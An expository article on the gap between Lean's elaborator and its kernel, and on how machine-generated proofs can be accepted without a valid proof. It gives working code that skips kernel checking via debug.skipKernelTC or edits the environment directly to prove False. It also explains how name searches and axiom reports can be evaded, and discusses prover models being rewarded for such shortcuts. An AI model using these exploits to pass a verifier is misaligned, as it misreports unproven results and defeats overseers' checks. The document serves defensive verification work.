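# Exploits of the gap between Lean's elaborator and its kernel in machine-generated proofs

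## How Lean turns a proof script into a checked theorem

Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and a computer checks that each proof establishes its theorem. It is also a general programming language, and its developers wrote most of Lean in Lean. Mathematicians mainly use it with Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives the library's size as 2.5 million lines in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). AI developers train language models to write Lean proofs because Lean checks each attempt automatically.

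Lean's elaborator is a large program that turns what a person or a model writes into a complete formal proof, filling in everything the author left out. The kernel is a small program that checks whether the result is a proof of the stated theorem. The frontend is everything except the kernel, including the parser, the elaborator, the error messages and the editor display. The gap between frontend and kernel matters in late 2026 because major results found with AI rest on Lean proofs too long for anyone to read. One of these is the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is the subject of the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

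### From source text to a finished term

A very small theorem goes through the same steps as a large one:

```lean
theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The part between the colon and `:=` is the statement, and the part after `:=` is the proof. The word `by` opens a script of tactics, which are small programs that each build a piece of the proof. The tactic `rfl` (for "reflexivity") proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing.

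The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* divides the processing of a file into parsing, macro expansion, elaboration, kernel checking and compilation. Lean finishes elaborating each command before parsing the next. The parser turns the command's characters into a tree, and macros then rewrite convenient notation in that tree into more basic notation. Users can extend both the grammar and the macros, and an extension takes effect from the next command. The meaning of `1 + 1 = 2` therefore depends on the commands above it in the file and on the file's imports.

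The elaborator then produces a term, an expression in Lean's core logic with nothing left implicit. For the statement above the term looks roughly like this:

```lean
@Eq Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat)
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 1 (instOfNatNat 1))
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 1 (instOfNatNat 1)))
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2))
```

The elaborator has interpreted the numerals as natural numbers (`Nat`), since nothing in the source ruled that out. It has also chosen a meaning for `+` by selecting `instAddNat`, a type class instance. A type class instance is a stored definition that Lean selects automatically to give a symbol its meaning on a given type. If the elaborator had picked another instance, the same source line would state a different theorem.

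Lean treats the proof the same way. It runs the `rfl` tactic, which returns the term `Eq.refl (1 + 1)`. `Eq.refl` is the basic rule that `a = a` for any `a`. The elaborator also records information for the editor that the kernel doesn't use, such as the state of the proof after each tactic.

### The kernel's check and the stored declaration

The elaborator now bundles the name, the statement and the proof term into a declaration, which is Lean's word for any named definition, theorem or axiom. It passes the declaration to `Lean.addDecl`, a function that calls the kernel.

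*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checker, describes the steps of the kernel's check. The kernel confirms that the name is not already in use, that the statement is a proper type (in Lean's logic a proposition is a type, and its proofs are the values of that type), and that the statement contains no loose variables. To establish that the proof term proves the statement, the kernel then works out the term's type and tests whether it equals the stated type. In the example, the term `Eq.refl (1 + 1)` has the type `1 + 1 = 1 + 1`, while the stated type is `1 + 1 = 2`. The kernel unfolds `+` through its instance to the addition function on natural numbers, computes 2, and finds that the two types agree. If the stated type were `1 + 1 = 3`, the kernel would compare 2 with 3 and reject the declaration, whatever the tactic had reported.

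This is why nobody needs to trust a tactic. The course notes *LoVeXX ALookUnderTheHood Demo* illustrate this with a one-line tactic, `remove_goals`, that empties the list of things left to prove. If someone used it on `False`, which has no proof, the tactic would finish without an error. But it would have built no proof term, and the kernel rejects any declaration that still has a hole in it. The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and compare results. Nanoda, written in Rust, is one of several such kernels.

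A declaration that passes goes into the environment, Lean's table of all current declarations. When a later proof uses `one_add_one` by name, the kernel looks up the theorem's statement in the table and accepts it without rechecking the proof.

Once Lean has processed the whole file, it saves the new declarations in a compiled .olean file. The file stores the terms exactly as they were in memory, so a later session can load them directly. That session normally does not check them again. Lean's documentation for the environment describes a trust level, and at any level above zero the kernel treats imported declarations as correct. Lean skips the check to save time. Even con-leche, a fast new kernel that ships with Lean, takes about 100 seconds on eight threads to check all of Mathlib, as de Moura reports, and few users would accept that wait each time they opened a file.

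All of this depends on every entry in the environment having passed the kernel at some point. The manual's chapter on elaboration describes every route into the environment as going through the kernel, though it acknowledges that metaprograms could add unchecked entries by "jumping through hoops". The documentation of the environment lists a function that adds a declaration without type checking and warns that using it "compromises soundness". `Lean.addDecl` itself respects an option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, that switches the check off. Ordinary commands meet the condition, but the environment doesn't enforce it. Bugs could also break it, since Lean elaborates several declarations in parallel and joins the results afterwards.

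### Code that runs while Lean is checking

A metaprogram is Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file and that can build terms, syntax or declarations. Every tactic is one. Metaprograms are not confined to proofs, however. A file may contain this line:

```lean
#eval IO.FS.writeFile "/tmp/note" "written during the check"
```

Lean writes the file to disk as soon as it reaches the command, before anyone runs a finished program. Hey There Buddo!'s blog post *Lean Metaprogramming Etudes* (2026) opens with a similar example. Its main advice is to work entirely inside the elaborator, where code has "the full power" to handle syntax, terms and tactics. Even importing a module can run code, because Lean executes any initialization blocks in the imported files before it reads the new file's first command.

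All of this happens in the same process as the kernel, with access to the same memory. After a kernel bug came to light in July 2026, some people suggested banning metaprogramming. De Moura (2026) rejects this idea in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. He argues that the elaborator is "untrusted by design", so soundness cannot depend on it never building a bad term. An attacker could also bypass the elaborator by writing .olean files directly or modifying memory. He concludes that the kernel must reject bad declarations "on its own, in its own process".

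In an ordinary run of Lean, the kernel shares a process with the rest of the program, so *Type Checking in Lean 4* distinguishes between relying on that run and checking the proof separately. Someone who exports a finished proof to a file and checks it with separate software has to trust only that checker and the hardware and operating system under it. Relying on the run that produced the proof also requires trusting the parser, the elaborator and the rest of the frontend.

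Compiling AI-generated Lean code can also put the user's computer at risk. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes examining the 13 million lines of Lean in which Anthropic's models formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox before compiling it because AI-generated code "can in theory delete all your files".

### What a training loop counts as success

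A person working in an editor looks for the blue double check marks beside a proved theorem. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. A training loop or benchmark works much like a command-line build. It sends the model's text to Lean and turns the messages Lean returns into a score.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, set out such a scheme in full. Their outcome score g(Y) for an attempted proof Y is 1 if Y passes Lean and 0 if it does not. The model writes a group of attempts at the same theorem, and training pushes it towards each attempt in proportion to

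A = (g(Y) − mean) / (standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose that one attempt in eight passes. The mean is then 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the passing attempt gets an A of about 2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. If Lean's acceptance was mistaken, the strongest push in the group goes to the text that caused the mistake. The rarer success is on a given theorem, the stronger that push becomes.

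Kim and Yun also score individual tactics. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score differently from those at or after it. They derive these scores from Lean's error log, on the principle that "any tactic not marked as an error constitutes a verified reasoning step". This fairly describes what elaboration establishes for the standard tactics, but it would fail for a tactic like `remove_goals`, which proves nothing and raises no error itself.

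A check that looks only for errors can accept an unfinished proof. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof so that authors can work on one part of a file at a time. The elaborator replaces it with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which proves any statement, and the kernel accepts the result because a proof from an axiom is formally valid. Lean then prints the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'", not an error. According to Lean's documentation, the warning appears only if the option `warn.sorry` is on and the message log doesn't already contain errors.

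Evaluators therefore usually check for the word "sorry" in the submitted text, or for the warning in the output. A text search misses a placeholder in another file that the proof depends on. Some also ask for the list of axioms behind the theorem. *SafeVerify*, a script that compares submitted Lean code with a specification, was written because direct checking with the compiler leaves further openings. Its description lists manipulation of the environment by metaprograms, extra axioms and buggy tactics.

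### The axiom report

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, either directly or through other theorems. For the running example the answer is short:

```lean
#print axioms one_add_one
-- 'one_add_one' does not depend on any axioms
```

Colboubrani (2025) used this same equation in a discussion among Lean users, as an example of a theorem with an empty list. Most real mathematics depends on some or all of three standard axioms, which the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes as known to be consistent:

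- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: from the fact that a type has at least one element, one can obtain an element.
- `Quot.sound`: when a relation is used to group the elements of a type, related elements land in the same group.

A report is clean if it names no axioms beyond these three. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof or something it depends on is unfinished. Any other name needs an explanation, because Lean lets authors declare whatever axioms they like. The manual shows how an axiom asserting `False` yields a proof that 2 = 5. That theorem compiles, but the report lists the axiom. Uses of `native_decide`, a tactic that trusts Lean's compiler to carry out a calculation, also show up in the report because each use creates a new axiom.

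The command produces its axiom report by walking through the proof terms stored in the environment and collecting the axioms it meets, as *Can you prove that a proof doesn't use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains. It does not check those terms, so the report is accurate if the environment is sound but may be worthless otherwise. Nor can anyone state "this theorem uses no axioms" as a proposition inside Lean and have the kernel verify it. A September 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a record of discussions among Lean users, shows how the report can fail. Buzzard posted a theorem whose statement was `False` and whose proof was the single word `falso`, an entry already in the environment. The axiom report listed no axioms for it. He asked what would happen if he finished his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and someone accused him of cheating like that. Oliver Nash answered that,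 short of something like cryptographic signing, one has to trust that whoever changes the environment is honest.

### Honest and malicious proofs

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An honest attempt is meant to create a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, including bugs in tactics and other metaprograms, but not code that clearly serves only to get around the system, such as the use of `debug.skipKernelTC`. Code is malicious when it is meant to deceive the user, exploits bugs or attacks the system it runs on. The definition of malicious code also includes AI-generated proofs and programs that nobody has reviewed.

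The classification determines which checks a proof needs, and one can accept it without believing that any model means to deceive. A model trained on a score like Kim and Yun's gets the same reward for a valid proof and for a shortcut that Lean fails to flag, so training can reinforce either. Accepting the classification also doesn't mean expecting a particular proof to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of which came with some Lean code. Buzzard stresses that he has no reason to expect this code to fail the tests he recommends, but when he wrote, people had not yet run those tests for many of the papers.

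The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strong checks. The blue check marks, or a clean build, guard against incomplete proofs and unintentional bugs. The axiom report also guards against unfinished dependencies and custom axioms. According to the manual, both checks are meaningful only if one trusts whoever wrote the imported libraries to be honest. Two stronger checks are lean4checker, which sends stored declarations through the kernel again, and comparator, which also compares the result with a statement the verifier wrote. The manual recommends always using comparator when a proof may be malicious. A training loop that relies on error messages, and perhaps the axiom report, applies checks meant for honest work to proofs that the manual classes as malicious.

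### Three kinds of failure

Lean can appear to accept a theorem that it has not in fact established in three ways.

A declaration may enter the environment by a route that skips the kernel's check, and later proofs can then build on it. Buzzard's theorem of `False`, named `falso`, is an example. It had no valid proof, but Lean treated it as established because it was in the environment.

The kernel may check a different statement from the one the reader has in mind, even when nobody intends to mislead. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It looks right and compiles as a statement, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. Errors like this make a theorem impossible to prove, while others make it trivial to prove, and a search for accepted proofs will find the trivial ones.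 The kernel cannot detect either kind of error because it has no access to what the author intended.

Finally, Lean's report of the result may be wrong. Messages, check marks and axiom lists all come from the frontend, and a fault there can show success where there was none. *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Marc Ilunga, September 2026) includes a screenshot of blue check marks beside a nonsensical few-line proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug in a low-level function that extracts substrings. The bug was present in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 and has since been patched. Ilunga states that the kernel's logic was not at fault.

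In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny prepared seven short files for Lean 4.34.1, all of which build successfully. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls the number 1 prime. The axiom report, combined with strict rules on which axioms are allowed, exposes two of the tricks. Replaying the stored declarations catches a third, which skips the kernel. The remaining three alter definitions or types and pass every kernel check, including one by nanoda, so only a person who reads the statement and the definitions behind it will notice them.

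Bugs in the kernel itself are a separate problem. With these, the declaration reaches the kernel, the statement is the intended one and Lean's messages are accurate, but the kernel accepts a term it should reject. De Moura was responding to such a case from July 2026, in which an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's official kernel.

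## The option that switches kernel checking off

The easiest way to get an unchecked declaration into the environment is to turn on Lean's built-in option `debug.skipKernelTC` ("TC" stands for "type checker"), which is off by default. One line in a source file can set it for a single theorem or for everything that follows. Lean then stores those declarations without running the kernel's type check on them.

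### Why Lean has the option

Lean's developers introduced the option in July 2024, and the release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.10.0* (2024), describe it as a temporary workaround for kernel performance problems. A month earlier, Buzzard (2024), in *slow typechecking*, had asked other Lean users about a case in which the tactics seemed quick but the kernel then took up to 27.6 seconds on a single declaration. Eric Wieser guessed that the kernel was slower because it lacks the hints about which definitions to unfold that the elaborator can follow when testing whether two expressions are equal. Without them, the kernel may need a long calculation for a step that the elaborator settles quickly. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the independent kernel Lean4Lean, replied that the coming option would help users find out whether the elaborator or the kernel was slow.

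People still run into slow kernel checking. RexWang (2025), in *Lean 4.22.0 performance regression with kernel type checking*, posted a two-line proof about the squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 that took seconds in earlier versions of Lean and about 84 seconds from version 4.22.0 on. RexWang passed on a tip from Thomas Zhu that the proof would finish immediately with `debug.skipKernelTC` on, along with a caution that the option can produce false positives and is best avoided in practice.

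Version 4.10.0 also added `debug.byAsSorry`, which saves time by replacing every tactic script with `sorry`, so the tactics never run. According to the release announcement, Lean then issues a warning, and the axiom behind `sorry` marks the proof as unchecked. Under `debug.skipKernelTC`, the tactics run and build their terms as usual, but, in the announcement's words, a buggy tactic "could generate an invalid term without an error occurring". The developers intended `debug.skipKernelTC` for large refactorings, in which someone changes many proofs at once and doesn't want to wait for the kernel after each edit. They stress that users must switch it off again.

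### What Lean does when the option is on

The function that adds declarations reads the option each time someone calls it. In an older version of Lean, the relevant code amounts to this:

```lean
-- simplified
if debug.skipKernelTC.get opts then
  env.addDeclWithoutChecking decl
else
  env.addDeclCore decl
```

Here `env` is the environment, `decl` is the new declaration and `opts` holds the current settings. `addDeclCore` runs the kernel's type check and adds the declaration only if it passes. `addDeclWithoutChecking` adds it without the check. In newer versions of Lean, `addDeclCore` has a `doCheck` parameter, which is true by default. Setting it to false skips the type check. When the check is skipped, parsing and elaboration go on as before, and a tactic that fails still produces an error, but the kernel no longer compares the type of the finished proof term with the statement it is supposed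 to prove.

A single test can disable kernel checking because the kernel normally checks a proof only once. In an August 2024 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Kyle Miller wrote that, as far as he knew, the only way to invoke the kernel's type checker is to create a declaration and try to add it. The elaborator has its own type checker, which must handle incomplete terms, but a tactic can finish without calling it. Lean's documentation describes this checker as "an auxiliary method" that is separate from the kernel's type checker.

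After a file turns on `debug.skipKernelTC`, the user sees nothing unusual. *Options*, a list of the settings available with a 2026 version of Mathlib, reproduces the option's description, which includes a capitalized warning that proofs will go unchecked. Lean doesn't print this warning when a file turns the option on. The option still takes effect, according to recent documentation for the part of Lean that adds declarations. The only warning described there is the one for `sorry`. The documentation also describes a function that saves the settings of certain linters (programs that look for questionable code), but no record of which declarations skipped the kernel. The editor's check marks and a clean build therefore no longer show that the kernel accepted the proof, and a training loop that relies on Lean's messages would score the attempt as a success.

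The axiom report doesn't help either, because the option adds no axiom. In the discussion that Rute (2025) started with *A better Lean checker*, Carneiro defended the code behind the report as correct, "assuming that the kernel would construct the environment", an assumption this option breaks.

### A proof of False from an ordinary tactic

In May 2025, Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, asked Lean users for ways to derive a contradiction with `native_decide`, the tactic that trusts Lean's compiler. Robin Arnez pointed out that any method of proving `False` without that tactic would serve as well, and gave an example that uses `debug.skipKernelTC`. A simplified version is:

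```lean
set_option debug.skipKernelTC true in
theorem any_add [Add Nat] : (1 : Nat) + 1 = 2 := by
  simp

theorem absurdity : False := by
  have h : (0 : Nat) = 2 := @any_add ⟨fun _ _ => 0⟩
  exact absurd h (by decide)
```

The `[Add Nat]` in the first theorem makes addition an input, so the theorem means that f(1, 1) = 2 for every operation f that takes two natural numbers and returns a natural number. This is false for multiplication, for example, since 1 × 1 = 1. The second theorem uses the operation that always returns 0, for which the first theorem gives 0 = 2, a contradiction.

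The tactic `simp` rewrites a goal into simpler forms until nothing is left to prove. Its built-in procedure for adding numerals matched the symbol `+` between two numerals of type `Nat` without checking that the instance behind the symbol was the standard one, `instAddNat`. It therefore replaced `1 + 1` with 2, which left the goal 2 = 2. In ordinary use the shortcut does no harm, because people rarely define a second addition on the natural numbers.

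With the option off, Lean rejects `any_add` with a kernel error, although `simp` raised no error. The term that `simp` built proves 2 = 2, while the stated type is f(1, 1) = 2. To match them, the kernel has to unfold `+` through its instance, as it did for `one_add_one`. This time the instance is a variable, so there is no definition to unfold.

The shortcut in `simp`, which nobody designed to mislead, can be used to prove `False` when kernel checking is off. When checking is on, the user only gets an error message and perhaps an hour of puzzlement. Treating tactics as untrusted is useful in practice because it lets their developers take shortcuts for speed without the risk that a mistake becomes a theorem. Anyone who accepts a proof made under `debug.skipKernelTC` has to trust every tactic it uses. A dishonest author can exploit the option without finding a flaw in a standard tactic, by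 writing a custom tactic that closes any goal with any term. Under the option, nothing compares that term's type with the goal.

The second theorem in the example does not use the option, so the kernel checks its proof. The kernel accepts the proof because `any_add` is already in the environment. Since any statement follows from `False`, one unchecked lemma that implies `False` is enough to prove any later theorem, including theorems in other files that import the lemma.

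Arnez's own version went further, using `False` to prove that 2 divides −1. It passed that proof to an exact-division function, which is only meant for numbers that divide evenly. The function's formal definition gives −1, but the compiled code returned 0, and the mismatch produced a contradiction through `native_decide`. Arnez conceded that this hardly counted, since `False` was already available.

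### Searching for the option's name

An evaluator could search every submission for `skipKernelTC` and reject any file that contains it. This stops the example above and any other file that turns the option on in the ordinary way. Rejection is usually fair for a finished proof, since the Lean manual treats use of the option as circumvention. But this check can also catch harmless files, because the option may appear in a commented-out line, as it does in RexWang's post.

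Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, ran a search of this kind on L. Alpöge's Lean archive for the Riemann hypothesis. The search covered 175,187 source files and 16 terms, including `skipKernelTC` and `addDeclWithoutChecking`, neither of which appeared in any file.

A metaprogram can avoid such a search because Lean's settings are ordinary data. The code that adds a declaration receives them as a table of names and values, which other Lean code can change first. The metaprogram can also assemble the option's name from fragments while it runs, so that the full name never appears in the source. Or it can add the unchecked declaration directly, without setting the option. A search confined to `.lean` files can also miss options set in a project's build configuration.

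Schiller's list partly allows for this, because it also includes terms that point to metaprograms, such as `elab`, `run_cmd` and `addDecl`. The matches were few enough for Schiller to read them all. Two calls to `addDecl` copied existing declarations under new names, which sends them through the kernel, and none of the other matches added anything unchecked. Reading the metaprograms is a better defence than searching for one name, but it depends on finding them. The list does not include `#eval`, for example, which can also run code during the check. Schiller claims the result only for the listed words.

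Other filters have the same problem. Hatfield (2026), in *zero-trust AI benchmark*, describes a test of AI models on 297 unsolved conjectures that treats warnings as errors, bans 19 words and checks the axiom report. Only the word ban could catch `debug.skipKernelTC`, since the option produces neither a warning nor an axiom. Rute argued in the `native_decide` thread that banning particular tactics with a text pattern is the wrong approach. Rute was responding to an exploit that reached the compiler through a lower-level function, `Lean.reduceBool`, so a ban on the name `native_decide` would have missed it.

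Replay runs the kernel again without the original file's settings, so the option has no effect on it, however a file or metaprogram set it. In the example, replay fails at `any_add` if it covers the file containing that lemma. The Lean Language Reference lists metaprograms and tactics that add unchecked theorems among the things lean4checker guards against.

### Whether prover models have used it

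As of December 2026, there is no known documented case of a prover model using `debug.skipKernelTC`. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute discussed the possibility only as a hypothetical. Rute expected that if a model discovered the option during reinforcement learning, training would collapse quickly, and outsiders would never hear of it because the developers wouldn't release such a broken model. The option alone would not cause this collapse, since failing tactics still fail. But a model that also found a way to prove `False` could reuse it on every theorem and collect the full reward each time. If Rute is right, the lack of public cases is weak evidence about what happens inside training runs.

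Most published audits did not look for `debug.skipKernelTC`. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) documents a prover exploit that came from a bug in a tactic. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) examined the axioms behind every compiled proof in their experiments and found that some proofs depended on `sorryAx`. An axiom audit cannot detect `debug.skipKernelTC`, because a proof that skipped the kernel can have a clean axiom report. Schiller searched for the option by name, and that search is the most direct evidence that a large body of machine-written Lean did not use it, but it covers only one project.

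## Adding an unchecked theorem to the environment

A metaprogram can add a theorem to the environment without the kernel's check even when `debug.skipKernelTC` is off. *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023), posted on 23 September 2023, contains about a dozen lines of code that make Lean accept a proof of `False` in this way. The example had surprised Floris van Doorn, an experienced Lean user, the day before, which suggested to Limperg that few people knew about the problem. Buzzard's theorem of `False`, whose proof is the single word `falso`, was a reply to this post.

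### The example step by step

A lightly rewritten version, for the Lean of September 2023, looks like this:

```lean
import Lean
open Lean

elab "add_false" : command =>
  modifyEnv fun env =>
    let bogus := ConstantInfo.thmInfo
      { name := `falso, levelParams := []
        type := .const ``False [], value := .const ``False [] }
    { env with constants := env.constants.insert `falso bogus }

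add_false

theorem foo : False := falso
```

The `elab` block defines a new command, `add_false`, and the code that Lean runs when the command is used. The code first builds a record of the kind Lean keeps for every proved theorem, with `falso` as the name, `False` as the statement, and `False` again in the proof field. The proof field is invalid because a proof of `False` must have type `False`, whereas `False` itself has type `Prop`, the type of all propositions. The kernel would reject this record, but the code never calls the kernel.

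The last line of the block inserts the record into `env.constants`, the table of declarations, and `modifyEnv` makes the result Lean's current environment. Adding an ordinary theorem also replaces the old environment with a new one, since according to Lean's documentation, code never changes an environment in place. `Lean.addDecl` gets the new environment from the kernel, which returns one only if the declaration passes, whereas Limperg's command builds the new environment itself, without the kernel's check.

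The kernel does check `foo`. It looks up `falso` in the table, finds the statement `False`, which matches the statement of `foo`, and accepts the proof. The axiom report for `foo` is empty because it lists only axioms, and the record describes `falso` as a theorem.

Limperg noted that even Lean's strictest trust level, `--trust=0`, doesn't help. The documentation ties the trust level to whether the kernel treats imported declarations as correct, but Carneiro explained in the same thread that the setting affected the unfolding of macros in Lean 3 and "does absolutely nothing" in Lean 4.

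Another user, Shreyas Srinivas, asked whether the axiom report could also list everything in the environment that proves `False`. Buzzard answered that a cheat could insert some other false statement instead. Wieser added that the inserted theorem could even be a true result that the author "can't be bothered to prove". A search for contradictions would then find nothing. For example, if someone inserted Fermat's Last Theorem without its proof, every consequence drawn from it would still be true.

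Petur Vetle, who was concerned about verified software, inserted `falso` in the same way and used it to prove the false theorem that every index is within the bounds of every array. Lean lets a program use such a theorem to read from an array without first checking the index. Vetle then wrote a program that reads position 4 of a three-element array, and it compiled.

The most realistic misuse Limperg could think of was academic fraud. A researcher could hide the trick in a tactic that seems to automate everything and publish impressive results with it. Others might expose the fraud by trying the tactic and finding that it also proves false statements. This safeguard is weaker for a single machine-written file, because others may never run its tactics on another problem.

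### Deleted, swapped and circular declarations

The mathematician Adam Topaz proposed a command, jokingly named `im_not_evil`, that would confirm from inside Lean that the kernel had checked every declaration. Later that day Wieser posted a short command that uses the elaborator's type checker to compare a stored proof with its statement. It flagged `falso`, but other users soon described ways to get around this kind of check.

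Arthur Adjedj pointed out that someone could remove core definitions from the environment as easily as add to it. Declarations that mention the missing definitions would then no longer make sense, even though they were correct when the kernel checked them.

Topaz suggested replacing a definition with a bad one under the same name. `Lean.addDecl` would reject this because the name is already in use, but code that edits the environment's table directly bypasses that check. The swap is hard to notice because stored terms refer to definitions only by name. Suppose the environment contains a correct theorem that 4 is not prime, and someone replaces the definition of "prime" with one that every number satisfies. The theorem's stored text stays the same, but the kernel will now also accept a proof that 4 is prime, and the two theorems together give `False`. The kernel checked the two theorems against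 different tables, so an environment can be unsound even if every theorem in it once passed the kernel.

Miller improved Wieser's command by having it first check that the statement and the proof are well formed, which Wieser's comparison assumed. Miller then found that circular declarations get past the improved version too. In the simplest case, a theorem's statement is `False` and its proof is its own name. A program that checks this entry looks up the name, finds the statement `False`, and accepts the proof. The kernel normally prevents this because it checks a proof before the theorem's name enters the environment, so a proof can refer only to earlier declarations. To catch a circular declaration, a checker has to rebuild the environment in order, so that the name doesn't exist yet when the kernel checks the proof.

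Topaz had written a program that grades students' Lean exercises, and he added a test like Miller's to it. He could think of several ways for students to get around the test, so he also began to skim their code.

### A closed object in Lean 3, ordinary data in Lean 4

Wieser asked whether the same trick had worked in Lean 3, the previous major version, and Carneiro replied that it had not. The Lean 3 environment was an object written in C++, and Lean code could reach it only through a fixed set of functions. mathlib's *core / init.meta.environment*, a page of the Lean 3 documentation, lists the type `environment` without any visible fields, followed by the permitted operations, such as adding a declaration, adding a new data type or looking up a name. A Lean 3 metaprogram could submit a theorem for the system to add, but it could not access the table where the system stored theorems.

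Lean 4's developers wrote the environment in Lean. In Lean's 2023 documentation, it is an ordinary structure, a record with named fields. According to that documentation, the `constants` field contains the constants that the kernel has already type checked. In 2023 this was true in normal use, but the structure did not enforce it. Any Lean program that holds such a record can copy it with one field changed, and Limperg's code does only this.

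Metaprogrammers have legitimate reasons to work with environments as data. *Combining Envs* (Topaz, 2023) asks how to write a command that fetches a Lean project from GitHub, compiles a file from it and adds the resulting declarations to the user's current file. The user could then use a tactic from the project without making the project a permanent dependency. Aesop also combines environments, because it explores many partial proofs, each with its own environment, and must merge these environments when it assembles the final proof. In the *Lean.Replay* discussion (Morrison, 2024), Limperg explained that Aesop sends the declarations through the kernel again, which "seems safer" than copying them across.

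### The dispute over closing the interface

Adjedj proposed that the only way to change an environment should be the function that first passes each declaration to the kernel. He argued that users cannot make ill-typed terms, so they should not be able to make ill-typed contexts in which the kernel checks other terms.

Topaz objected that control over everything was one of the attractions of Lean 4, though he agreed that users should not be able to add a proof of `False`. Adjedj replied that his restriction would prevent this. The restriction would not have affected Topaz's plan for borrowing tactics, because he intended to add the declarations through the checked function. It would have blocked a use that Wieser mentioned, which was saving an environment to disk and loading it later without rechecking everything. Lean itself skips this recheck at every import, so a complete ban on unchecked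 additions would make ordinary work much slower.

Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, thought that no interface could solve the problem. Metaprograms run in the same process as the rest of Lean, which he called "inherently problematic for absolute soundness". Joachim Breitner went further, arguing that code that can perform any input or output could even replace the kernel with a tampered one, so complete protection against malicious proofs "seems simply impossible". Both recommended checkers outside Lean.

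Adjedj's restriction would therefore not stop a determined attacker, but it could still guard against mistakes in honest code. Wieser worried that badly written programs for generating routine theorems could skip the kernel by mistake. Srinivas accepted that nobody can defend against every attack on a computer's memory, but thought that people who verify software shouldn't have to worry about a bad tactic bypassing the check. Carneiro had already told Vetle that bypassing it by accident is "basically impossible", because it takes either a low-level function that nobody uses in practice or some way of breaking the type system. Nobody in the thread gave an example of it happening by accident.

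Carneiro had known about the exploit for some time but had not publicized it, because he regarded it as inherent in Lean 4's design. He argued that it was not a soundness bug and left the logic unaffected, since it bypasses the check rather than getting a bad proof through it. Chris Wong compared it to a way around the protections of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. A Rust program can overwrite its own memory through a special file that the operating system provides, and this doesn't count as a hole in the language.

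Carneiro proposed treating a proof assistant as a "proof compiler" that turns what the user writes into a proof in a simple low-level format. The compiler should be designed to produce correct proofs, but a small separate program should check them in its own process. He considered it "extremely risky" to run a large untrusted program and a small trusted one in the same memory unless the programming language completely prevents interference, and he thought C++, Lean and OCaml do not. He also pointed out that a Lean file can redefine `#print axioms`, so the axiom report may not come from the original command. Srinivas asked why Lean doesn't run its kernel as a separate server, and guessed that the reason was delay.

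Carneiro's account makes clear which program a user should trust, but many users did not understand Lean that way. Vetle thought compiling a proof and printing its axioms ought to be enough. Peiran Wu, who was about to start a Lean study group, had not known that a proof assistant differed from a proof checker, and wanted the official websites to explain the difference. Whether or not one calls the exploit a soundness bug, someone who relies on a clean build and an empty axiom report can end up believing a false theorem.

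Much of the disagreement depended on who would have a reason to cheat. Buzzard wasn't troubled, because he saw no motive for cheating in mathematics, especially once a checker could expose it. Carneiro argued that someone who breaks Lean gains nothing, because they still have no proof. This is true of a person who wants a proof, but a prover model in training is rewarded when the verifier accepts, whether or not a proof exists. Buzzard anticipated this case in 2023, remarking that it would be interesting to see language models discover the trick and start winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad with it.

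De Moura responded with a three-stage plan for external checkers. The first was a small program that would load .olean files and type check the declarations in them, which he considered sufficient for Limperg's example. The second was a checker that would read proofs in Lean's export format. In the long term, Chris Bailey's Rust checker, nanoda, would support Lean 4. Morrison released lean4checker, a tool for the first stage, three days after Limperg's post.

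### What later versions of Lean changed

Adjedj also got part of what he wanted. According to Lean's release notes (2023), version 4.2.0, which came out on 31 October, made private the function that constructs an environment record and the one that adds an entry to it. Limperg's code uses the first to copy the record with a new table, so it no longer compiles as written. At the same time, the developers added replay "as a safer alternative". It lets metaprograms move declarations between environments and sends them through the kernel.

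However, Lean still stores a private function under a longer name that includes the name of its module, and a metaprogram can build a term that uses that name. The change mainly prevents people from editing the table casually.

A larger change came with version 4.17.0 in March 2025, when the developers split the environment in two. According to Lean's release notes (2025), the split was meant to let Lean work on several declarations in parallel, and the notes do not present it as a security measure. Lean's *Note [Environment Branches]* explains the arrangement. The kernel environment takes declarations one at a time, in a strict order. The elaborator environment wraps around it and can branch, so Lean can start on a second theorem while still working on the proof of the first. The second can already refer to the first by name. Lean joins the branches when it needs the complete kernel environment,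 at the latest when it writes the .olean file.

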